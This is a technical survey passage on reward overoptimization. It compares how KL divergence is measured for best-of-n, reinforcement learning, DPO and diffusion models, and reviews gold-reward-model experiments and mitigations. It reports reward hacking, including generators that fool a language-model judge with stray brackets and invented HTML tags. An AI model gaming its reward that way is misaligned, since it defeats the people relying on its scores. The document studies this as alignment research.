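Giving every optimizer the same divergence budget is a fair test only if a nat represents the same amount of change for each. Experimenters calculate divergence from a formula for best-of-n, from sampled text for a language model, and from a sum over denoising steps for an image generator. These figures can differ even when the outputs have moved equally far from the original model's.

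### Computing the divergence

For one prompt $c$, the KL divergence between an optimized generator $\pi$ and the starting generator $\pi_0$ is an average log-ratio of probabilities over the outputs of the optimized one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid c)}{\pi_0(y\mid c)}\right]$$

Experimenters then average the divergence over prompts. An average of 2 nats can mean 2 nats on every prompt, or 20 nats on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest.

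For best-of-n, the divergence follows from ranks. Let an output's rank $u$ be the share of the starting generator's outputs that score below it. Ordinary outputs have ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the highest of $n$ ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$. Selection looks at nothing but rank, so this density is also the ratio of probabilities in the formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

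Best-of-16 therefore has a divergence of 1.84 nats. Divergence grows slowly with $n$, and reaching 10 nats requires an $n$ of around 60,000, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*.

The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is otherwise an upper bound, and a loose one when outputs repeat. In their example the generator has two equally likely outputs and only one is good. Best-of-16 almost always returns the good one, at a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. No larger $n$ can push it higher, although the formula keeps growing. The formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the likeliest output. That is negligible for a long paragraph but not for a one-word answer. For such cases they propose an estimate that depends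 on $\varepsilon$, the starting probability of the output that best-of-n returned:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big)+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

In the two-output example with $n=16$, it returns the correct value, 0.69. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the upper bound to continuous outputs, such as images. For such outputs, the formula is exact unless the reward model gives many of them the same score.

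A language model trained by reinforcement learning has no such formula, but it does compute the probability of every token it produces. The log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, and averaging this sum over responses sampled from the trained model gives an unbiased estimate. Summing the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position gives a less noisy estimate. Some experimenters divide by the length, so a reported 0.05 nats per token is 10 nats for a response of 200 tokens.

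Estimating divergence from sampled responses can also miss rare behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a model that imitates the original model 99% of the time and otherwise returns one string, whose log-probability under the original is about −1,340. The divergence is 13.35 nats, but 37% of batches of 100 responses would not contain the string, and those batches would give an estimate of about zero.

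Image generators are harder, because many different sequences of noise can lead to the same picture and nobody can add up their probabilities. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, note that the divergence of the finished images has no closed form, and they use the sum over steps instead. For a sampler that adds noise of size $\sigma_t$ at step $t$, this path KL is

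$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\left[\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta(y_t,t,c)-\mu_0(y_t,t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right],$$

where the average runs over denoising runs of the tuned generator. In their own penalty, Jena and colleagues use the plain squared difference between the two networks' noise predictions, without the factor at each step that would convert it into nats. That is fine for a penalty, but the resulting number doesn't belong on an axis next to $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

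### Path KL overstates how far the images have moved

The chain rule for KL divergence splits the path KL in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}}=\mathrm{KL}_{\text{output}}+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{route given the output})\big]$$

The last term measures how differently the two generators produce the same picture, a difference that isn't visible in the picture itself. The term is never negative, so the path KL is never smaller than the output KL.

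The path KL can be much larger than the output KL. For example, a generator with a single pixel might start at zero and add 40 independent noise terms, each of variance $\sigma^2$. If tuning shifts the average final value by $m$, the output KL is $m^2/(80\sigma^2)$ however the shift is divided among the steps. The path KL is the same if every step contributes equally, but it is $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$, or 40 times as much, if the last step contributes the whole shift. DRaFT-K tends to concentrate the shift in the late steps because it differentiates only the last $K$, but its factor should be smaller than 40 because the early steps change too.

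Best-of-n has equal path KL and output KL because it chooses among complete denoising runs by their finished images and doesn't change how any given image is produced. The usual plot, which places a tuned generator at its path KL and best-of-n at $\log n-(n-1)/n$, therefore puts the tuned generator too far to the right. This understates the proxy reward it gains per nat and makes its turning point appear too late. Comparing two tuned generators by path KL can mislead in the same way if one makes its changes late in the chain and the other spreads them out.

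The path KL has no usable value for a deterministic sampler, because the formula divides by $\sigma_t$, which is zero at every step. From the same noisy array, the two generators move with certainty to different arrays, so neither can produce the other's result. The output KL may still be finite. If the original generator returned its starting noise and the tuned one returned that noise plus $m$, the output KL would be $m^2/2$. But for a real network, computing it means tracking how each sampler stretches and squeezes a space with thousands of dimensions.

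Developers like deterministic samplers because they need fewer steps, though the quality is slightly lower, as Gao, Zha and Zhou (2025) point out in *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning*. One workaround is to run both networks with a noisy sampler and report the resulting path KL, but this describes a somewhat different generator from the one being tested. A well-trained diffusion network produces nearly the same distribution of images with either sampler, but this isn't guaranteed after reward tuning.

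Divergence has to be measured even when two runs use the same penalty weight. Jena and colleagues tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion with DRaFT and a KL penalty, using the same reward models for both. At a weight of 10, the larger model, SDXL, made high-quality images. The smaller one, version 1.4, broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. This is odd, because a stronger penalty should keep a model closer to the original. One possible cause is the instability in the earlier two-dimensional example, where a penalty made plain ascent overshoot unless the steps were tiny. Each setting took a separate run of 32 GPU-hours, so few experimenters will try enough weights to find two settings with matching divergence.

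### How many nats a Gaussian proxy needs

Suppose the starting generator's proxy rewards follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Exponential tilting with strength $b$ raises their mean by $b$ standard deviations and produces a divergence of $b^2/2$ nats. No optimizer can reach the same mean with a smaller divergence. The table compares this minimum with the divergence of best-of-n.

| $n$ | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | Nats for best-of-n | Nats for tilting |
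|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 3.14 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 5.25 |

Best-of-16 is a crude method, but it comes very close to the optimum. It uses 1.84 nats to gain 1.77 standard deviations, which is 0.28 nats more than necessary. Tilting would gain 1.92 standard deviations with the same 1.84 nats.

The surplus also has an exact meaning. Take any optimizer and the tilted distribution with the same average proxy reward. The optimizer's divergence from the start, minus the tilted distribution's, equals the divergence between the two of them:

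$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_b\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)$$

An optimizer with almost no surplus must therefore produce a distribution close to the tilted one. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves a result of this kind for language models and uses simplified language models to study how best-of-n behaves as responses get longer.

Other selection rules come even closer to tilting. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) observe that $n$ is a coarse control. The smallest step, from one draw to two, already adds 0.19 nats of divergence. Their soft best-of-n picks among the candidates at random, with odds that grow exponentially with the score, so an experimenter can set the divergence to values between these steps. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) still picks the highest-scoring candidate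 but sets the number of candidates to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. When the proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, the result stays within 0.007 nats of tilting.

The comparisons above concern the proxy reward. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) point out that the argument that best-of-n is nearly optimal assumes selection by the true reward. They find that when the proxy is poor, a softer version of best-of-n does better because it does not always pick the top-scoring sample. Language models trained with reinforcement learning tend to have more surplus divergence than either method, since reinforcement learning uses more nats than best-of-n for a modest gain. Gao and colleagues had to fit different curves to reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

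### A ceiling that holds for every optimizer

Aouad and colleagues prove a limit on the held-out gain that doesn't depend on how anyone optimizes. Their model has a large universe of possible responses. Each has its own held-out reward, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability $p$. The reward model's developers have $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, and they chose the pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The starting generator also knows nothing about the rewards. If the optimized generator stays within a budget of $K$ nats, its average held-out gain $\Delta$ satisfies

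$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof is short. The part about $K$ uses a standard inequality: for any function $f$, the average of $f$ under the optimized generator is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the starting one. Let $f=t(R-m_0)$, where $R$ is the held-out reward and $t$ is any positive number. The rewards are Gaussian, so the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

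$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice, $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, turns the right-hand side into $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The bound in $M$ comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which at most $2pM$ on average are admissible for the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing a response outside the data gains nothing on average. The gain is therefore at most the expected maximum of zero and the rewards, measured from $m_0$, of the admissible responses in the data. The same exponential trick bounds this expected maximum by $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

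With $p=0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, the second limit is 4.17 standard deviations, and it becomes the tighter of the two once the budget exceeds 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit only to 4.69. Aouad and colleagues construct datasets and proxies that reach the ceiling to within a constant factor. In their experiments with best-of-n and tilting, the peak held-out reward grew with $M$ roughly as predicted.

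The ceiling applies to pathwise optimizers in this model, because a learned reward model's gradient contains no information that wasn't in the comparisons. But the independence assumption is strong, since it means that a comparison between two blurred images gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalize, and most start from a pretrained network that has learned a lot about quality before the first comparison. So the limit in $M$ is a guide to how the ceiling grows rather than an estimate of the ceiling for a particular reward model.

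Mroueh derives the same $\sqrt{K}$ ceiling for any reward whose tails under the starting generator are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and notes that no algorithm can exceed it.

Optimizers with the same ceiling can still change the held-out reward by very different amounts. Applying the first half of the proof to $-R$ gives a floor of $-\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so at 2 nats the held-out reward may have risen or fallen by up to two standard deviations. In the earlier example with the narrow direction, plain ascent used 1,250 nats for a gain of 0.25.

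Two optimizers with the same divergence and the same proxy gain can still differ in held-out reward. For example, let the held-out reward $r$ and an unrelated flaw $e$ be independent standard Gaussians among the starting outputs, and let the proxy be $0.8r+0.6e$. Each optimizer below shifts the means of $r$ and $e$ and has a divergence of exactly 2 nats.

| Optimizer | Shift in $r$ (held-out gain) | Shift in $e$ | Proxy gain |
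|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting | 1.60 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| A | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| B | 1.92 | −0.56 | 1.20 |

A and B have the same divergence and proxy gain, yet A has not improved held-out reward at all and B has improved it more than tilting would. This is possible because both use more divergence than they need: tilting would reach their proxy gain of 1.2 with only 0.72 nats. A pathwise and a sampling-based optimizer with the same proxy gain can differ in held-out reward only if at least one of them uses more divergence than that gain requires, because otherwise both would produce the tilted distribution.

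### Heavy tails

A more basic objection is that a small KL divergence may not protect against overoptimization at all. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting generator, there are generators with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the starting one. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of a reward above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $x$.

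Suppose the proxy reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for $x\ge1$, which makes its average 1.5. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, while keeping relative probabilities above and below that threshold the same, increases the average to about 16.5 with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 in the same way gives the same average with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the held-out reward has light tails, its gain must approach zero as the divergence does. The average proxy reward is then eleven times higher, while the generator's quality is almost unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

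A robustness result helps explain this. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) adapts an earlier theorem showing that a KL penalty of weight $\alpha$ maximizes the worst-case reward over a set of errors. An error $\Delta r$, the amount by which the proxy overrates an output, belongs to the set if $\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\exp(\Delta r/\alpha)]\le1$. Errors in the set can therefore be large only on outputs that the starting generator $\pi_0$ rarely produces. When overestimates are heavy-tailed, this expectation is infinite for every $\alpha$, so the guarantee doesn't apply at any penalty weight.

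Current reward models for language don't seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly Gaussian. The results for random strings of tokens were less clear. They then searched for extreme scores with an adversarial method that uses the reward model's gradient to propose token swaps. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340. Returning it 1% of the time would incur a large KL penalty but raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so the penalty works as intended here. They didn't search every string, and their result doesn't carry over to image scorers, whose inputs a pathwise optimizer can change continuously.

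Readers of an early version, the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that if a few outputs score high enough to dominate training, developers should notice them as outliers. The post had said that a policy that produces such outputs is impossible to distinguish from the original by watching its behaviour. The post's author conceded the point and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but still worried about future training methods whose inner workings people can't inspect.

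Kwa and colleagues also accept that the theorem shows such policies exist, not that training finds them. Whether training finds them should depend on the optimizer. In the example above, best-of-n would need about a billion draws to get one reward above 1,000, whereas a pathwise optimizer could reach that level if the reward happened to increase along its path.

Light-tailed error does not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty makes the held-out reward grow without limit. Overoptimization is still common, and they suspect this is because error and quality are not independent in practice. In their example, the proxy scores outputs of unusual quality exactly and ordinary outputs with noise. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.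 But an output with a high enough score is almost always an ordinary one with a large positive error, so selecting for extreme scores yields average quality.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use this distinction to advise on how hard to select. Their theory supports best-of-n when the reward distribution has light tails and more cautious methods when the tails are heavy.

### Other scales

Every alternative to KL divergence hides something too.

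| Scale | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Updates | Step size and batch size; best-of-n makes no updates |
| Reward queries | The extra information in a gradient |
| Gradient evaluations | All the work of sampling-based optimizers, which make none |
| Compute | Whether the cost comes once or with every output |
| KL divergence | The direction of the change, and rare but extreme outputs |
| Proxy gain | How far the outputs moved to achieve it |
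| Chi-squared divergence | Most changes to ordinary outputs |
| Wasserstein distance | Anything the chosen measure of similarity ignores |

Two runs can rank differently by reward queries than by compute. Suppose an image takes 40 denoising steps and a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. DRaFT-1, which differentiates only the last step, needs the equivalent of about 42 forward passes through the generator for each image. A policy-gradient update that trains on all 40 steps needs about 160. Both make one reward query per image, but DRaFT's query also returns the reward's gradient with respect to every colour value in the image. Best-of-16 needs no training, but it takes 640 forward passes for every image it delivers.

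Chi-squared divergence is the average squared ratio of an output's new probability to its original probability, minus one, with the average taken under the starting generator. It is much more sensitive than KL to outputs that have become many times likelier. Mroueh bounds it by $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ for best-of-n, or 7.3 for $n=16$. In the Gaussian case, tilting to the same proxy gain has a chi-squared divergence of 21.6, so tilting has the larger chi-squared divergence even though it has the smaller KL. Best-of-16 never makes any output more than 16 times as likely, while tilting has no such limit.

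This sensitivity is useful against heavy tails. The 0.15-nat change in the example above has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. If a reward's starting standard deviation is finite, its average can rise by at most that standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, however heavy its tails. The forum post suggests capping the ratio of probabilities for any single action, which works on a similar principle. But a few rare samples dominate any estimate of chi-squared divergence, and the estimate is close to useless for a distribution that has moved far.

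Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It needs samples and a distance between outputs, but no probabilities, so it works for deterministic samplers. Ichihara and colleagues use the cosine distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning, and average it over the sampled responses. For images, this could miss what a pathwise optimizer is likely to produce, such as a faint pattern across the pixels that may raise the proxy reward a great deal while barely changing the image's embedding.

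### A reporting protocol

No single scale is enough to compare optimizers, but most of the numbers are easy to record during a run. A comparison that readers can interpret would do the following.

1. Use one reward model, starting generator, set of prompts and sampler throughout, including the same guidance or sampling temperature. Give the mean and standard deviation of the proxy reward before optimization, so that readers can convert gains into standard deviations.
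2. Plot held-out reward against proxy reward first, since both axes mean the same thing for every optimizer. Compare routes only over the range of proxy reward that all the runs reach.
3. Label each divergence as an output KL or a path KL, and as a total or a per-token average. If best-of-n appears on the same axis as a path KL, state which way the bias runs.
4. Report the surplus over tilting at each checkpoint. For modest gains, a large pool of scored outputs from the starting generator is enough to compute tilting's divergence, which is $b$ times the tilted average of the proxy reward minus $\log\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^{b\hat r}]$. With a path KL, the result is only an upper limit on the true surplus.
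5. For a deterministic sampler, leave the path KL blank and give a Wasserstein distance, computed with a network unrelated to the reward model.
6. List updates, reward queries, gradient evaluations and total compute separately, with training costs apart from the cost per delivered output.
7. Give the turning point on each scale, with its spread over repeated runs. If held-out reward was still rising at the end of a run, report the last checkpoint as a lower limit.

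Once the pool exists, the best-of-n curve takes little extra computation. OpenAI describes an estimator that considers every subset of size $n$ at once. With the $N$ outputs sorted from worst to best by proxy reward, the $i$-th has weight $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$, and the weighted average of the held-out rewards estimates the result of best-of-n. The same pool works for every $n$ up to $N$.

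The sweep should continue well beyond the first peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that held-out reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger under best-of-n and similar methods, but this requires a condition on how held-out reward varies with proxy rank. Suppose held-out reward is 10 in a narrow band around the median rank, 1 in an equally narrow band around the 99th percentile, and zero elsewhere. Its average rises from $n=1$ to $n=2$, falls until $n=6$, and then climbs to more than three times its first peak near $n=100$. An experimenter who stopped at $n=8$ would report overoptimization and miss the higher reward near $n=100$.

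## Language-model experiments with a gold reward model

The most detailed overoptimization curves for language models come from experiments in which a large gold reward model replaces human judges. These experiments compare best-of-n with policy gradients or exponential tilting. As of December 2026, no published text experiment appears to have added a pathwise optimizer, which uses the reward model's gradient, and scored it with a held-out reward. The text results therefore mostly show how far optimizers can differ when none of them uses that gradient.

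### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 models. In most runs, the starting generator had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been trained to imitate human-written responses. The 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and used the rest for validation. They shifted all scores so that the starting generator's average score was zero.

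They then optimized the proxies with best-of-$n$, for $n$ up to 60,000, and with PPO. They set PPO's KL penalty to zero except when studying its effect, and mostly kept the other settings at their defaults. They warn that different settings might produce different trends.

Results for a single question can be erratic. The table shows what best-of-n returned for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" with a proxy of 12 million parameters.

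| $n$ | Answer | Proxy reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Selection picks the correct answer, the sponge, at $n=10$, but picks the tornado at a larger $n$. The gold score later recovers only because selection then picks the pothole, which the gold model scores above the sponge. The smooth curves in the paper average over many questions and measure quality only by the gold model's scores.

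### Two fitted laws and their turning points

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator. Gao and colleagues fitted the held-out gain with a different formula for each optimizer:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two optimizers and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the held-out reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the gain erodes. The experimenters found the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to $n=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right at the very start of a run.

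Each turning point is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n,

$$\alpha-2\beta d=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^\star=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R(d^\star)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^\star=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^\star)=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

Best-of-n loses its whole gain when $d$ reaches twice its value at the turning point, or four times the KL divergence there. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain when $d$ reaches $e$ times its value at the turning point, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence there.

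The exponential also makes the turning point for reinforcement learning much more sensitive to the proxy than the one for best-of-n. Suppose $\alpha/\beta$ is 3 for both optimizers and a better proxy raises it to 3.3. The turning point moves from 2.3 to 2.7 nats for best-of-n, and from 55 to 99 nats for reinforcement learning. An error of the same size in the fitted ratio would shift the predicted turning point just as much.

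Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ under reinforcement learning, while a single $\alpha$ fitted all proxy sizes. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Generator size mattered less than the experimenters expected. The 6-billion-parameter generator gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its held-out reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

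Gao and colleagues trace $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to different kinds of error. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise, the expected gold gain would be a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

Such noise makes the proxy overstate progress, but it can't produce a turning point. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers are better may learn to reward length, and then keep rewarding it well past the point where it helps.

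### Different in KL, similar in proxy reward

The held-out reward rose and then fell over a much larger range of KL divergence with PPO than with best-of-n. The divergence of best-of-n grows only slowly with $n$, whereas each PPO update starts from the result of the last one, and without a penalty PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. At the same divergence, the held-out reward may already be falling for best-of-n but still rising for PPO.

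Gao and colleagues reject KL divergence as a common scale for comparing optimizers, partly because it increases with changes that have nothing to do with the reward. A model that comes to write "large" instead of "big" has moved away from its starting distribution, even though its proxy and gold scores may stay the same. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. KL divergence still gave clean trends when they compared runs of the same optimizer.

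The two optimizers looked much more alike when the experimenters plotted gold score against proxy reward. PPO started with a larger gap between the two scores, so it needed more proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold score. Best-of-n therefore had the better curve for light optimization, but PPO later reached a higher peak gold score. If a pathwise optimizer's curve differed from PPO's by about this much, the difference alone would not be evidence that the reward gradient caused it.

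The way best-of-n selects responses partly explains how its results resemble and differ from PPO's. For a given prompt, let $g(s)$ be the average held-out reward of the starting generator's responses with proxy score $s$. Best-of-n selects by proxy score alone, so it doesn't change the relative frequency of responses with the same score. Its average held-out reward is therefore the average of $g$ over the scores it selects. PPO changes weights that all responses share, and it can make one kind of high-scoring response much more common than another. When it does, $g$ no longer determines the result. A pathwise optimizer can do the same.

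### A larger experiment that trains no generator

In 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and used the gold model to judge 300 pairs of responses to each prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For evaluation, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

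They compared best-of-n with exponential tilting, which they applied without any training. They gave each response in the pool a weight proportional to $\exp(b\,\hat r)$ and computed the weighted average of the gold scores. The weighted pool approximates the distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach if it converged perfectly. This leaves out everything that happens during training, and they list policy training as future work.

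Their main question was how the peak held-out reward grows with the number of comparisons $M$. The limit that their theorem places on what $M$ comparisons can achieve suggests growth with $\sqrt{\log M}$. With noiseless labels, that form explained almost the same share of the variation under both methods:

| Proxy size | $R^2$, best-of-n | $R^2$, tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.992 | 0.991 |
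| 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 4 billion | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. It separates $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ less clearly. The two did about equally well for the smallest proxy, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ did better for the two larger proxies when labels were noiseless.

The agreement between best-of-n and tilting is less informative than it looks, because both depend on a response only through its proxy score. Both therefore average the same function $g$ and differ only in how they spread probability over the scores. The pool also limits the divergence either method can reach. Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of 8.0 nats, and tilting can't exceed $\log 8{,}192$, or 9.0 nats, even if it puts all its weight on one response. Policy-gradient runs often reach much larger divergences.

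### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and still overoptimize. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the fact that the ideal generator under a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ is the exponentially tilted one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

$$\hat r(c,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid c)}{\pi_0(y\mid c)}+\text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

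The constant cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two responses, so developers can fit the generator directly to a fixed set of human comparisons, without sampling during training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty weights, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones. In most settings, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose penalty often peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. The smallest model's win rate declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

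Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well, so the data don't show that direct methods follow the reinforcement learning formula rather than the best-of-n one.

DPO does not score fresh samples with a reward model or differentiate a reward model with respect to the text, so a generator can pass its turning point without either step. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the reward implied by the formula above had little or no correlation with the win rate, which made it a poor guide to quality.

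### Whether a KL penalty does more than stop a run early

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward PPO reached at a given KL divergence, but not the held-out reward. The penalty only made the run settle sooner, much like early stopping. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on the settings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* holds instead that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence but may need more training steps.

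In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty helped even though they allowed early stopping in every run. They trained models to follow instructions using a learned reward model. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the results. The table shows win rates against reference responses.

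| Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

This comparison somewhat favours the penalties, because the experimenters tuned the strength of each one, while runs without a penalty had no such setting. It also compares best checkpoints rather than held-out reward at equal KL divergence, so it doesn't directly contradict Gao's result.

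The KL penalty normally measures distance from the starting generator, but a reference reset replaces that reference with the current generator at regular intervals. In theory, $i$ rounds with penalty weight $\lambda$ have the same ideal endpoint as one long run with weight $\lambda/i$, so a weaker ordinary penalty should do just as well. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained to summarize posts, Ackermann and colleagues found that no ordinary penalty weight matched the resets when they plotted gold score against KL divergence. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. The path of training must have mattered, since the theoretical endpoint was the same. A different model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not benefit, scoring 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them.

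They attribute the gain to the shape of the reward around the trained generator. If the proxy score changes sharply between two similar outputs while true quality changes slowly, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. Their other method, gradient regularization, avoids such sharp peaks by subtracting a multiple of $\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathbb E[\hat r]\rVert^2$ from the objective. This gradient is with respect to the generator's weights and can be estimated with a policy gradient, so the method doesn't need the reward model's own gradient. The supporting theory assumes continuous outputs, which suits images better than text. The method also doesn't protect against flat peaks where the proxy score is wrong.

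The arithmetic experiments had an exact held-out reward, since a program could check the answers. When a small language model acted as judge, the accuracy of a generator with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty. Generators learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. Accuracy was 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. But a penalty can also hold back useful learning. When a reliable rule replaced the judge, a generator with 0.5 billion parameters reached 52.1% without a penalty and 44.2% with one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some large reasoning models train successfully without a KL penalty, and argues that an optimizer with a smaller budget still maximizes the same flawed proxy.

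Other experiments change which responses the optimizer learns from. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much the reward model's last layer would have to change before a better-than-average response counted as worse than average, or the reverse. For response $j$ in a group, the answer is

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|\hat r_j-\bar r|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert},$$

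where $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of the response, and the bars mark group averages. Their method gives responses with a small $\Delta_j$ less weight, and can even reverse their effect. Ordinary GRPO peaked near 100 nats, and the new method finished with a higher gold score than that peak. Perfect early stopping could not have closed the gap. However, both methods collapsed when the KL penalty was very weak. The experimenters also chose each method's settings by its gold win rate, so the gold score wasn't fully held out.

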